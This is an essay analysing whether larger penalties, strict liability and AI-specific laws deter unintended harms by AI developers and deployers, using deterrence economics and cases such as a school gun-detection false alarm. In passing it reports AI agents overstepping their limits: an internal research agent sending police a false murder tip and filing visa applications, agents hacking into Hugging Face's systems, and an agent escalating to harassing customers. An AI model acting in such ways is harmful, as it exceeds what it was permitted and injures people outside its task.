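# Do harsher penalties deter unintended harms by AI developers and deployers?

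## What does it mean to deter a harm that nobody intended?

Deterrence is the prevention of harmful conduct by the threat of a penalty. The theory was developed for crime, where the offender usually intends the act. Harm from artificial intelligence is often unintended, as when a company skips a test to meet a launch date, an employee misreads an alert, or a system behaves in a way its makers had never seen. Lawmakers and commentators nevertheless propose heavier penalties and wider liability. In October 2026, Kahn reported in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (2026) that support was growing for strict liability, which would make AI companies liable for harm their systems cause whether or not anyone was careless.

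On October 20, 2025, software that searches school camera images for guns flagged Taki Allen, a student holding a bag of chips at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who did not know it had been cancelled, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. In Tsui and Sottile's CNN story, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, Allen says the police made him kneel, put his hands behind his back and cuffed him.

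Omnilert, which built the software, is the developer, and the school district that used it is the deployer. If the district had faced a fine of $100,000 for sending armed police after an unarmed student, and the state had raised the fine tenfold the year before, would the evening have gone differently?

The threat of a penalty probably would not have changed what the principal did between 7:04 and 7:23, because someone who hasn't seen a message can't weigh the consequences of ignoring it. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal opened the alert from a text message, paused the video to enlarge the image, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet.

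In the months before, however, someone had decided who would get the alerts, in what format, and how much practice they would have in reading them. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Investigators were told that administrators had been trained in person, but nobody produced attendance logs, and the inspector general could not verify the claim. The threat of a $1 million fine might have led whoever made those decisions to design a better text message.

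### The expected penalty

*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), published by the US Department of Justice's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, describes deterrence as a theory of choice in which people balance the benefits of a crime against its costs. It draws on the criminologist Daniel Nagin, whose *Deterrence* separates two effects. General deterrence is the effect of a threatened penalty on everyone who might incur it. Specific deterrence is the effect of an actual punishment on the later conduct of whoever received it. If Baltimore County were fined and retrained its staff as a result, that would be specific deterrence, while the same response from schools in Ohio would be general deterrence. Proposals for harsher AI penalties aim mainly at general deterrence, because they are meant to change what companies do before anyone gets hurt.

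How well a threatened penalty deters could depend on its certainty, severity and speed. Severity is the size of the penalty a court or regulator imposes. Certainty is the chance that somebody detects a harm or breach, traces it to the responsible party and penalizes that party. As Nagin points out, this chance is the product of the chances of each step. If half of all harms of some kind come to light, investigators trace half of those to the right company, and 80 percent of the traced cases end in a penalty, certainty is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20 percent.

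Harms involving AI can be hard to trace to whoever developed or deployed the system. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was.

Theorists have studied the speed of punishment least, partly because its effect is ambiguous even in theory. Nagin notes that anyone would rather pay a fine next year than today, but that it is not irrational to want to get a prison term over with. Lawsuits are slow in any case. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that many take several years to go from filing to final judgment, and some take decades.

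The economist Gary Becker combined certainty and severity in an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when he expects to get more out of it than out of anything else he could do with his time and resources. If p is the probability of conviction, f the size of the punishment in money or its equivalent, and Y what the offence brings in, then the offender can expect

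p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U stands for how much a given sum is worth to him. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the punishment comes down to a single number, p × f. This is the expected penalty: certainty multiplied by severity.

Suppose a company can save $300,000 by skipping a safety test. Skipping it creates a one-in-ten chance of a serious harm that the test would have prevented, and the penalty for that harm is $5 million. If 20 percent of such harms lead to a penalty, the expected penalty per harm is $1 million. The expected penalty per skipped test is a tenth of that, or $100,000, so skipping leaves the company $200,000 ahead on average. If the penalty were ten times larger, skipping would cost $1 million on average, and running the test would be cheaper. Better detection could also make the test cheaper than skipping it. If every harm led to the original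 $5 million penalty, skipping would cost $500,000 on average, which is more than the test costs.

Detecting more offenders requires spending on investigators and courts, while a legislature can raise a fine at almost no cost. Becker concluded that if offenders care only about the average penalty, society loses least by letting the probability of conviction fall close to zero and raising the punishment to match. This economic case for severity depends on how people feel about risk. A 2 percent chance of losing $50 million and a 20 percent chance of losing $5 million both cost $1 million on average, but people who dislike risk fear the first more, while people who like risk fear the second more. We need evidence to determine which group real offenders resemble.

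Becker's approach requires that someone make a choice, though he said it did not require perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". In the example, the company knows about the test and decides whether to run it. Nobody chose to have police handcuff Taki Allen, so a penalty could at most have changed how much care people took beforehand. Economists of accident law have worked on this version of the problem.

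### From intention to strict liability

Lawyers have a scale for how far a person meant the harm he caused. The usual American reference is the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962. Suppose a chatbot tells parents to give a child ten times the right dose of a fever medicine. An employee who wrote the error in so that children would come to harm acted purposely. A manager who didn't want to hurt anyone, but was aware that harm to some child was practically certain, acted knowingly. If a tester had warned of a substantial risk and the manager released the chatbot anyway without a good reason, he acted recklessly, which means he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If no one at the company noticed the risk, anyone who should have noticed it acted negligently.

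For both recklessness and negligence, the code requires "a gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. The standard is lower in tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, because negligence there is only a failure to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts decide what was reasonable by looking at safety statutes, industry standards and expert opinion, among other things.

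For deterrence, the most important line on the scale is between recklessness and negligence, because a reckless person has noticed the risk and a negligent one may not have. Courts often don't need to determine whether the risk was noticed. Under the code, proof of recklessness also satisfies any requirement of negligence, and a civil plaintiff who shows that a company took too little care does not have to show whether anyone there had thought about the risk. A finding of negligence can therefore cover both a company that weighed the danger and went ahead and one where nobody thought of it. Only the first company made a decision about the danger that a larger penalty could have changed.

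Strict liability, at the far end of the scale, makes a person or company responsible for a harm whether or not they took reasonable care. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is liable if the animal hurts someone, whatever precautions he took. Courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, though judges are reluctant to add new activities. The *Model Penal Code* calls the criminal version absolute liability and largely confines it to minor offences.

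Strict liability determines when someone has to pay, not how much, so it is different from harsher punishment. In Becker's terms, it mostly raises p, the probability of having to pay, since the victim no longer has to prove that the company was careless.

### What the penalty can consist of

Compensatory damages make the defendant pay for the victim's loss. The prospect of paying them can make a company more careful, even though lawyers don't class them as punishment. Their size depends on the harm, so a legislature that wants a stronger deterrent has to use something else. Punitive damages are sums beyond the victim's loss that courts award to punish and deter.

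The penalty for an unintended harm can come years later, as a crash in Florida shows. In April 2019 a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour, killed a 22-year-old woman and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025, more than six years after the crash, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to the Chinese news site iFeng in *Model S Autopilot Kills Bystander* (2026). In July 2026 three state attorneys general asked the appeals court to throw the verdict out, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages.

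Unlike damages, regulatory fines don't require a victim. An agency can fine a company for skipping a required test even if nothing went wrong. In the worked example above, that would remove the one-in-ten chance of harm from the calculation. Every skipped test would be a breach, and the chance of a fine would depend on how many of them the agency finds.

Van der Merwe and colleagues expect criminal punishment only in egregious cases. It can mean a fine for the company, or a fine or prison for an individual. No other penalty on the list can send someone to prison, a sentence the company cannot serve for them.

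### Shortcuts, lapses and surprises

The legal scale is meant for deciding who must answer for a harm. To predict what a bigger penalty will do, it is more useful to ask what, if anything, the person or company was deciding when things went wrong. On that basis, unintended AI failures fall into three types.

Someone takes a calculated shortcut when they know about a risk but skip the precaution to save time or money. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a company that releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it. Within months, a criminal uses the model to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The company took a calculated shortcut if it knew the risk and skipped the evaluation to save time.

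A lapse is a failure to notice a risk or to take a precaution that the person or company intended to take. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to their operators, lists the unbounded retry loop, where an agent repeats a failed action without end, among ordinary faults. An engineer who meant to limit the retries but forgot has had a lapse.

An unforeseeable failure is a harm that reasonable care at the time would not have revealed or prevented. It is hard to be sure that any real case qualifies. Kahn describes one possible example from October 2026, when the AI company Anthropic disclosed that an internal research agent had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The company seems to have learned of this months afterwards, while reviewing its logs. Perhaps a careful company would have foreseen it.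 But now that this kind of failure is known, the next company whose agent writes to the police will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

Making a penalty ten times larger can directly discourage a deliberate shortcut, because the person considering it weighs the benefit against the penalty. Nobody makes that comparison during a lapse, so the larger penalty can only work beforehand, by encouraging the checklists, training and staffing that make lapses rarer. If a failure is unforeseeable, there is by definition no reasonable precaution for the penalty to encourage, though fear of it might lead a company to reduce or stop the risky activity.

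The type depends on what people knew and decided, which the system's behaviour does not show. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes a customer-service agent instructed to reduce cancellations. The agent discovers that guilt-laden follow-up messages work, and escalates until it is harassing people. If the deployer read the complaints and let the agent run because cancellations were falling, this was a shortcut. If someone was supposed to review the messages each week and did not get round to it, it was a lapse. The first deployer to see this pattern might have called it unforeseeable, but that defence is weak now that published lists of known failures include it.

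Many AI harms are intentional, but the developer may not be the one who intends them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, has a classification with 560 unintentional incidents and 416 intentional ones, and the intentional share has been growing on MIT's incident timeline, which draws on the same catalogue. If a swindler commits fraud with an AI voice generator, the developer may not have intended the fraud, and its failure to guard against it could be of any of the three types.

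A single incident can also mix these kinds of failure. At Kenwood, the false alarm was an error that the district expected from time to time and employed human reviewers to catch. The principal's failure to see the cancellation was a lapse. The training behind it consisted, according to the inspector general, of a few meetings and no individual instruction. The lapse resulted from a shortcut if somebody had decided that more training would cost too much, or from an earlier lapse if nobody got round to organising it. In the Tesla case, the driver reached for his phone years after the company designed Autopilot, and a threat to one would not necessarily have affected the other.

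A harm can therefore be unintended even if the decision that led to it was deliberate. The developer in the computer-worm example never wanted a worm, but it did decide to release the model without a careful evaluation. If its managers had expected to pay ten times as much for the consequences, they could have taken that into account in their decision.

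## What penalties do AI developers and deployers face at the end of 2026?

Most AI-specific laws penalise a company for failing to publish or report required information, or to build in a safeguard, whether or not anyone gets hurt. When an AI system hurts someone, the company behind it mainly faces more general laws on negligence, product liability and, in principle, criminal hacking. Some breaches of the AI-specific laws are easy to spot. For example, anyone can check whether a company has published its safety plan on time.

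The table lists the main rules and one prominent bill. Turnover means a company's total sales, and a frontier developer is a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Rule | Who it applies to | What triggers the penalty | Mental state | Maximum | How a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Developers and deployers | Selling or using a banned system | Affects the size of the fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Complaints, national regulators |
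| EU AI Act, most other duties | Developers and deployers | For example, not marking AI-generated output | Affects the size of the fine | €15 million or 3% | Complaints, national regulators |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | Breach of a duty, or a false answer to the European Commission | Intent or negligence | €15 million or 3% | Commission requests and evaluations |
| EU Product Liability Directive, for products sold after December 9, 2026 | Developers and other manufacturers | Harm from a defective product | None | The victim's loss | Victims sue |
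| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Not publishing, not reporting, or not following the company's own safety framework | None for most breaches | $1 million per violation | Published documents, incident reports, whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Missing reports, false statements | None for a missing report | $1 million, then $3 million | Incident reports |
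| US tort law | Developers and deployers | Harm | Negligence, or none under strict liability | The victim's loss plus any punitive damages | Victims sue |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Anyone | Access to a computer without authorisation | Knowledge or intent | Fines and prison | Criminal investigations |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (proposed) | Operators and developers of AI agents | Hacking by an agent | Recklessness for operators, negligence for developers | Criminal and civil penalties | Victims, state and federal prosecutors |

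### Fines under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, has the highest fines. One of its bans, which took effect on December 2, 2026, covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of an identifiable person who has not consented. As Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the ban has different tests for deployers and developers. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A developer can break it without wanting anyone to make such material, if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. In the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, a deployer has to act purposely, but a developer could face the Act's top fine for something close to negligence.

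Under Article 99, which governs most fines under the Act, regulators must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set the amount. The article leaves unclear whether they can fine a company for a breach that was neither. The EU's data protection law has a similar list, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case involving the property company Deutsche Wohnen, that a fine under that law requires at least negligence. Courts may well read the AI Act the same way. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, explicitly allows the European Commission to fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach. An unforeseeable failure would probably not lead to a fine under either article.

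The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) is an interview with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Uuk says that about three weeks after getting its powers, the Commission asked some developers what safety practices they had and how they were complying. He cites a report by the news service MLex that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among them. A company that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover, the same maximum as for breaking the underlying rule. With these requests, the Commission can find lapses that no victim would notice. How much it finds depends on its staff and its willingness to use these powers, and Uuk notes that Axel Voss, a member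 of the European Parliament, has criticised its enforcement as too weak.

Other parts of the Act don't apply yet. A 2026 package of amendments delayed a core part of it, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Compensation in Europe

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defective product kills or injures someone, damages property or destroys private data, the manufacturer is strictly liable, though the victim must still show a defect. The directive makes that easier by letting a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

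A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Where the defence is available, the directive gives companies little reason to guard against unforeseeable failures. It still gives them reason to keep up with research, because they remain liable if existing knowledge could have revealed the defect, even if they were unaware of that knowledge.

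Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, could not have used it when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in the summer of 2026. The directive also covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service, and the agents were running in an internal test.

The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped victims suing for negligence to prove that the company's fault had caused their harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. On October 22, 2026, the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to bring it back. Stanciuc reports that the Socialists wanted to revive it, as did the Greens. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, called for a liability law that would also cover testing and development.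 Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

### State laws on reporting

The United States has no general federal AI statute, so states have written their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Departing from the published framework is a violation even if no harm follows, so a developer that promises a test and then skips it could face a penalty. But because developers write their own frameworks, cautious lawyers might advise them to promise less.

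New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, before the governor negotiated changes, set those maximums at $10 million and $30 million.

Neither law sets a penalty for the harm itself. After an attack like the computer worm described earlier, the developer might owe California nothing under SB 53 if it had published its framework, followed it and made any report the law required. Neither law would apply to Omnilert or Baltimore County's schools, because gun-detection software is not a frontier model.

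California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further bills in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent safety assessments and audits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Neither changes SB 53's $1 million ceiling, but independent assessors might notice when a company has not done what it claims.

Colorado's 2026 law, which replaced an earlier AI act, deals with harm more directly. It covers discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems have influenced. In these cases, developers and deployers share fault in proportion to how much each was to blame (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

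The federal government could still override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against them. It threatens states with the loss of federal funds, according to the Office of Senator Chris Murphy, who joined Senator Brian Schatz in a bill to repeal it. But an executive order can't strike down a state statute, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to do that. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft from September 2026 would have overridden state AI laws. In October, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026) was still urging Congress to replace the patchwork of state rules with a federal law.

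### American law on harm

A victim who sues a company for negligence usually has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take enough care, and that this failure caused a sufficiently foreseeable injury. Companies have sometimes hoped to argue that the AI system acted on its own, but California's AB 316 rules out that defence in civil cases (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*).

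How much a careless company then pays depends on the state. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a victim who loses $100,000. The jury puts 1 percent of the fault on the victim, 1 percent on a rich defendant and 98 percent on a poor one. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the rich defendant owes $1,000. In a state with joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, a victim who was even slightly at fault gets nothing. Maryland, where police handcuffed Taki Allen, is one of the few states that still follow it.

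Juries may also blame the wrong party. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 people in the US to act as jurors in two of four imagined cases, including a faked kidnapping and a loss of data. At first, 36 percent put some of the blame on the AI system. The researchers then told them that software can't legally be at fault and had them divide the blame again. In 27 to 73 percent of these cases, depending on how one counts, they moved some of the system's share to the victim or the user, though they could have moved it all to the deployer. The participants read short descriptions online and did not deliberate as a jury would. If real jurors do the same, deployers will pay less than their conduct warrants, and in Maryland they might pay nothing.

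Regulators can also act. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission could use its power over "unfair and deceptive" practices, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). California's attorney general opened an inquiry into OpenAI the same day and has since sued the company.

Criminal law has been harder to apply. Prosecutors who use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not rely on the current law for such a case. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in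 the field, disagreed, at least about repeat incidents, arguing that only the first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they were capable of it. But knowing what agents are capable of seems insufficient, because a company can know that its agents sometimes hack without knowing that they are about to break into a particular computer, and the test in the Justice Department's guidance is what the defendant knew at the time.

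### Bills that would add liability for harm

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026 to close this gap. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it, but a day later LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they planned to. According to Mills's summary, the bill would make operators liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, and developers liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, what their system could do.

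"Had reason to know" is the language of negligence. A developer who never thought about the danger could face criminal charges, which is a large change from a law that requires knowledge. Kajunju's argument would be much stronger under this standard, because after the incidents of 2026 few developers of capable agents could say they had no reason to know. The dispute would then be about which safeguards were reasonable. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that state attorneys general could bring cases as well as federal prosecutors. The bill would therefore raise the certainty of a penalty as well as widen its reach.

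Other proposals focus on compensation. The AI LEAD Act of 2025, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would let victims bring product liability claims under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Ohm went further at the Senate hearing, recommending strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyberattack causes death or serious physical injury. All three would mainly raise the certainty of having to pay rather than the severity of the penalty.

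Senate negotiators have discussed a broader duty of care. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported in September that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that the government could seek to block the release of some models. A blocked release could cost a company racing to launch far more than a fine.

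The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is closer to the state reporting laws. It would require companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue to report serious incidents and to be able to shut down their most advanced models. The maximum penalty would be $20 million a day, according to a Politico report that Lieu's office posted.

### How large the maximum penalties are

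SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply their penalties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty is always less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation is less than 0.6 percent. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005 percent, or about 26 minutes of revenue. Under the AI Act, the same company's 3 percent fine would be $600 million and its 7 percent fine would be $1.4 billion. A state could seek penalties for several violations, but it would have to prove 600 of them at $1 million each to match the 3 percent fine.

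The proposed Kill Switch Act would be severe for a company just above its threshold. If the company had $500 million in annual revenue, all from AI, the maximum penalty would be 4 percent of that revenue per day, or all of it after 25 days. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would reach 3 percent after a month.

The maximum European fine is usually a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. Jarovsky explains that companies one size up, known as small mid-caps, also get the lower maximum for failing to mark AI-generated output, but not for breaking the ban on sexual images. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could therefore pay up to €3 million for failing to mark output and up to €35 million, more than a third of its turnover, for breaking the ban.

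In the earlier example, a company saved $300,000 by skipping a safety test. Suppose it had promised that test in its SB 53 framework. Even if California always sought the full $1 million, the fine would outweigh the saving only if the chance of paying it were above 30 percent. If the company had $20 billion in revenue and the AI Act required the test, a $600 million fine would outweigh the saving at any chance above one in 2,000. Actual fines may be well below the maximum, in which case the chance would have to be higher.

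Skipping a test can also save a company much more than the cost of the test if it lets the company launch sooner. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $385 million a week. If launching a model a week early raised that week's revenue by 1 percent, the company would gain about $3.85 million, more than the highest penalty for a single violation in either California or New York.

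## How is a larger penalty supposed to make a company more careful?

Economists of accident law treat care as something a company buys. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Some accidents would still happen under such a law, because preventing them would cost more than the harm they do. The usual mathematical version comes from the economist Steven Shavell. His *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compares the two rules by how well they lead people to reduce accident losses. He assumed that people neither fear risk nor enjoy it, and that the legal system costs nothing to run.

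### How much care is worth buying

Suppose a company spends x on care. The chance of harm is p(x), which falls as x rises. If harm occurs, there is a probability q that the company has to pay a sum F. The company chooses x to make its total cost as small as possible:

x + q × p(x) × F

Here F is severity and q is certainty, so q × F is the expected penalty for each harm. Another euro of care is worth spending if it takes more than a euro off the expected payment. The company therefore stops when

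−p′(x) × q × F = 1

where p′(x) is the change in the chance of harm from one more euro. It is negative, because care reduces the risk. If q or F goes up, the left side rises above 1, and the company buys more care until the two sides are equal again. Doubling q has the same effect as doubling F.

Suppose a company can spend €1 million a year on testing that cuts the yearly chance of a €100 million harm from 5 percent to 2 percent. If the company always has to pay for the harm, testing reduces its expected payments by €3 million a year (3 percent of €100 million), so testing is worthwhile. If it has to pay only one time in five, testing saves just €0.6 million, less than it costs, and the company skips it. A large enough increase in either the payment or the chance of having to pay would make testing worthwhile again.

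| Chance of having to pay (q) | Payment (F) | What testing saves per year | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100 million | €3 million | Yes |
| 0.2 | €100 million | €0.6 million | No |
| 0.2 | Just over €167 million | Just over €1 million | Yes |
| Just over 1/3 | €100 million | Just over €1 million | Yes |

Real companies can choose how much testing to do. Suppose each €1 million of testing removes 60 percent of the remaining risk, so that the first million still cuts the risk of harm from 5 percent to 2 percent. With q at 1 and F at €100 million, the company would spend about €1.66 million on testing and leave a risk of about 1.1 percent. Doubling the payment would add about €0.76 million of testing and lower the risk to 0.55 percent. A second doubling would add the same amount of testing but lower the risk only to 0.27 percent. Each doubling prevents less harm than the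 one before. The formula fits calculated shortcuts better than lapses. For an unforeseeable failure, p′(x) is zero, meaning that more spending on care doesn't reduce the risk, so no penalty will make the company more careful.

### Multiplying damages when some harms go unpunished

With q at 0.2, a payment of €170 million would be enough to make the company run its €1 million test. It wouldn't be enough if the test cost €2 million, even though the test would still prevent €3 million of expected harm. For the company to make the right decision in both cases, its expected payment has to equal the harm. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell worked out that the payment should be the harm divided by the chance that the company has to pay.

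F = harm ÷ q

In the example, F would be €500 million, made up of €100 million in compensation and €400 million in punitive damages. Testing would then save the company €3 million a year, the same amount it saves society.

The multiplier depends on how likely a company is to escape liability, not on how badly it behaved. If everyone can see who caused a harm and the victims are sure to sue, the probability of liability, q, is close to 1, and this reasoning doesn't justify punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell made that argument about the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989.

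The award against Tesla in the Florida Autopilot case was about 5.7 times the company's share of the loss. By the formula, that would be right if about 18 percent of similar harms led to a payment. The cut that the three attorneys general proposed would reduce the total to four times the loss, which would be right if 25 percent did. It is hard to know which percentage is closer to the truth, because no count includes the harms that never came to light. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will be constitutional. Punitive damages of nine times the compensatory damages bring the total to ten times the loss, which by the formula is too little if fewer than about 10 percent of harms lead to a payment.

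### Negligence and the edge of the standard

So far the company has been strictly liable. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. American lawyers often define this with Judge Learned Hand's formula from a 1947 case, under which skipping a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L). For the €1 million test, P is the 3 percentage points of risk it removes, so P × L is €3 million and a company that skips the test is negligent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, notes that scholars still debate this view of negligence.

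Under negligence, a company that meets the standard owes nothing even if the harm happens, so testing eliminates the whole expected payment. With q at 1, testing saves €5 million a year under negligence, compared with €3 million under strict liability. The company would run the test if q were above one fifth under negligence, or above one third under strict liability.

This jump is smaller if courts can identify causes well, since victims have to show that the carelessness caused their injury. If courts could tell exactly which harms the test would have prevented, an untested company would pay only for those, which are three in five of the harms it causes. Its expected payment would be €3 million again, and a negligence rule would have no advantage.

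Raising the penalty has no effect on a company that is already safely above a clear standard, but the standard for AI developers is far from clear. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) says that a reasonable developer would have to know the common techniques but not the latest research, and that copying the rest of the industry is no defence if the whole industry is careless. It also points out that the risk framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment".

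*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Richard Craswell and John Calfee, 1986) shows that such vague standards can make people take too little care, because a careless defendant might not be held liable, or too much, because extra care also improves the odds in court. Suppose our company has run its test, leaving a 2 percent risk, but a court would still find it careless four times out of ten. For €500,000 it can buy documentation that lowers the chance of that finding to one in ten. This reduces its expected payment by 2 percent × 30 percent × €100 million, or €600,000, so the company buys the documentation, though it makes nobody safer. If the €100 million payment doubled, the company would be willing to spend up to €1.2 million on documentation.

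Choi suggests judging AI developers by the customs of their profession, as courts judge doctors and lawyers. This standard would be easier to predict, but it would also let the industry decide how much care is enough. Larger penalties would then make a company more careful only if it had fallen behind its peers.

### What strict liability adds

After testing, our company still has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a €100 million harm, which costs other people an average of €2 million a year. Under negligence, the company pays none of this. If the product earns €1.5 million a year after the cost of testing, the company keeps selling it, and society is €500,000 a year worse off. Under strict liability with q at 1, the company would withdraw the product.

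Economists use the term "activity level" for how much of a risky thing someone does, as opposed to how carefully he does it. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because the view is a bit nicer. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but hardly any court would call driving them negligent. If drivers were strictly liable, he would take the longer route only if he valued the view more than the expected harm to others from the extra driving. American courts usually reserve strict liability for dangerous activities that are also uncommon. Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) argues that they should apply it to common dangerous activities too.

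Strict liability also rewards precautions that no court would think to require. A developer might suspect that an untried way of monitoring its agents would prevent break-ins. Under a negligence rule, it gains little by trying the method, because no judge will blame it for omitting a precaution that nobody uses. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for those break-ins, so it saves money whenever the method prevents one.

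### The argument over AI

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants strict liability for frontier AI on both grounds. His paper *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that courts should treat training such systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. If he ran someone over in his SUV, he writes, a court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or the trip was worthwhile. Similarly, he thinks a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability if someone bypassed its safeguards to run a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Safety research hasn't solved the problem, so best practice may not be good enough, and the companies know better than regulators what else might help. Weil would also allow punitive damages for near misses, to cover disasters too large for anyone to pay for.

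Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find the release itself negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to use. A jury could reason the same way about an AI system. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him, the company said it had tested the system thoroughly. These cases are weak evidence, because hardly any have reached a verdict. But if juries come to treat releasing a dangerous system as careless, negligence will cover much of what Weil wants from strict liability.

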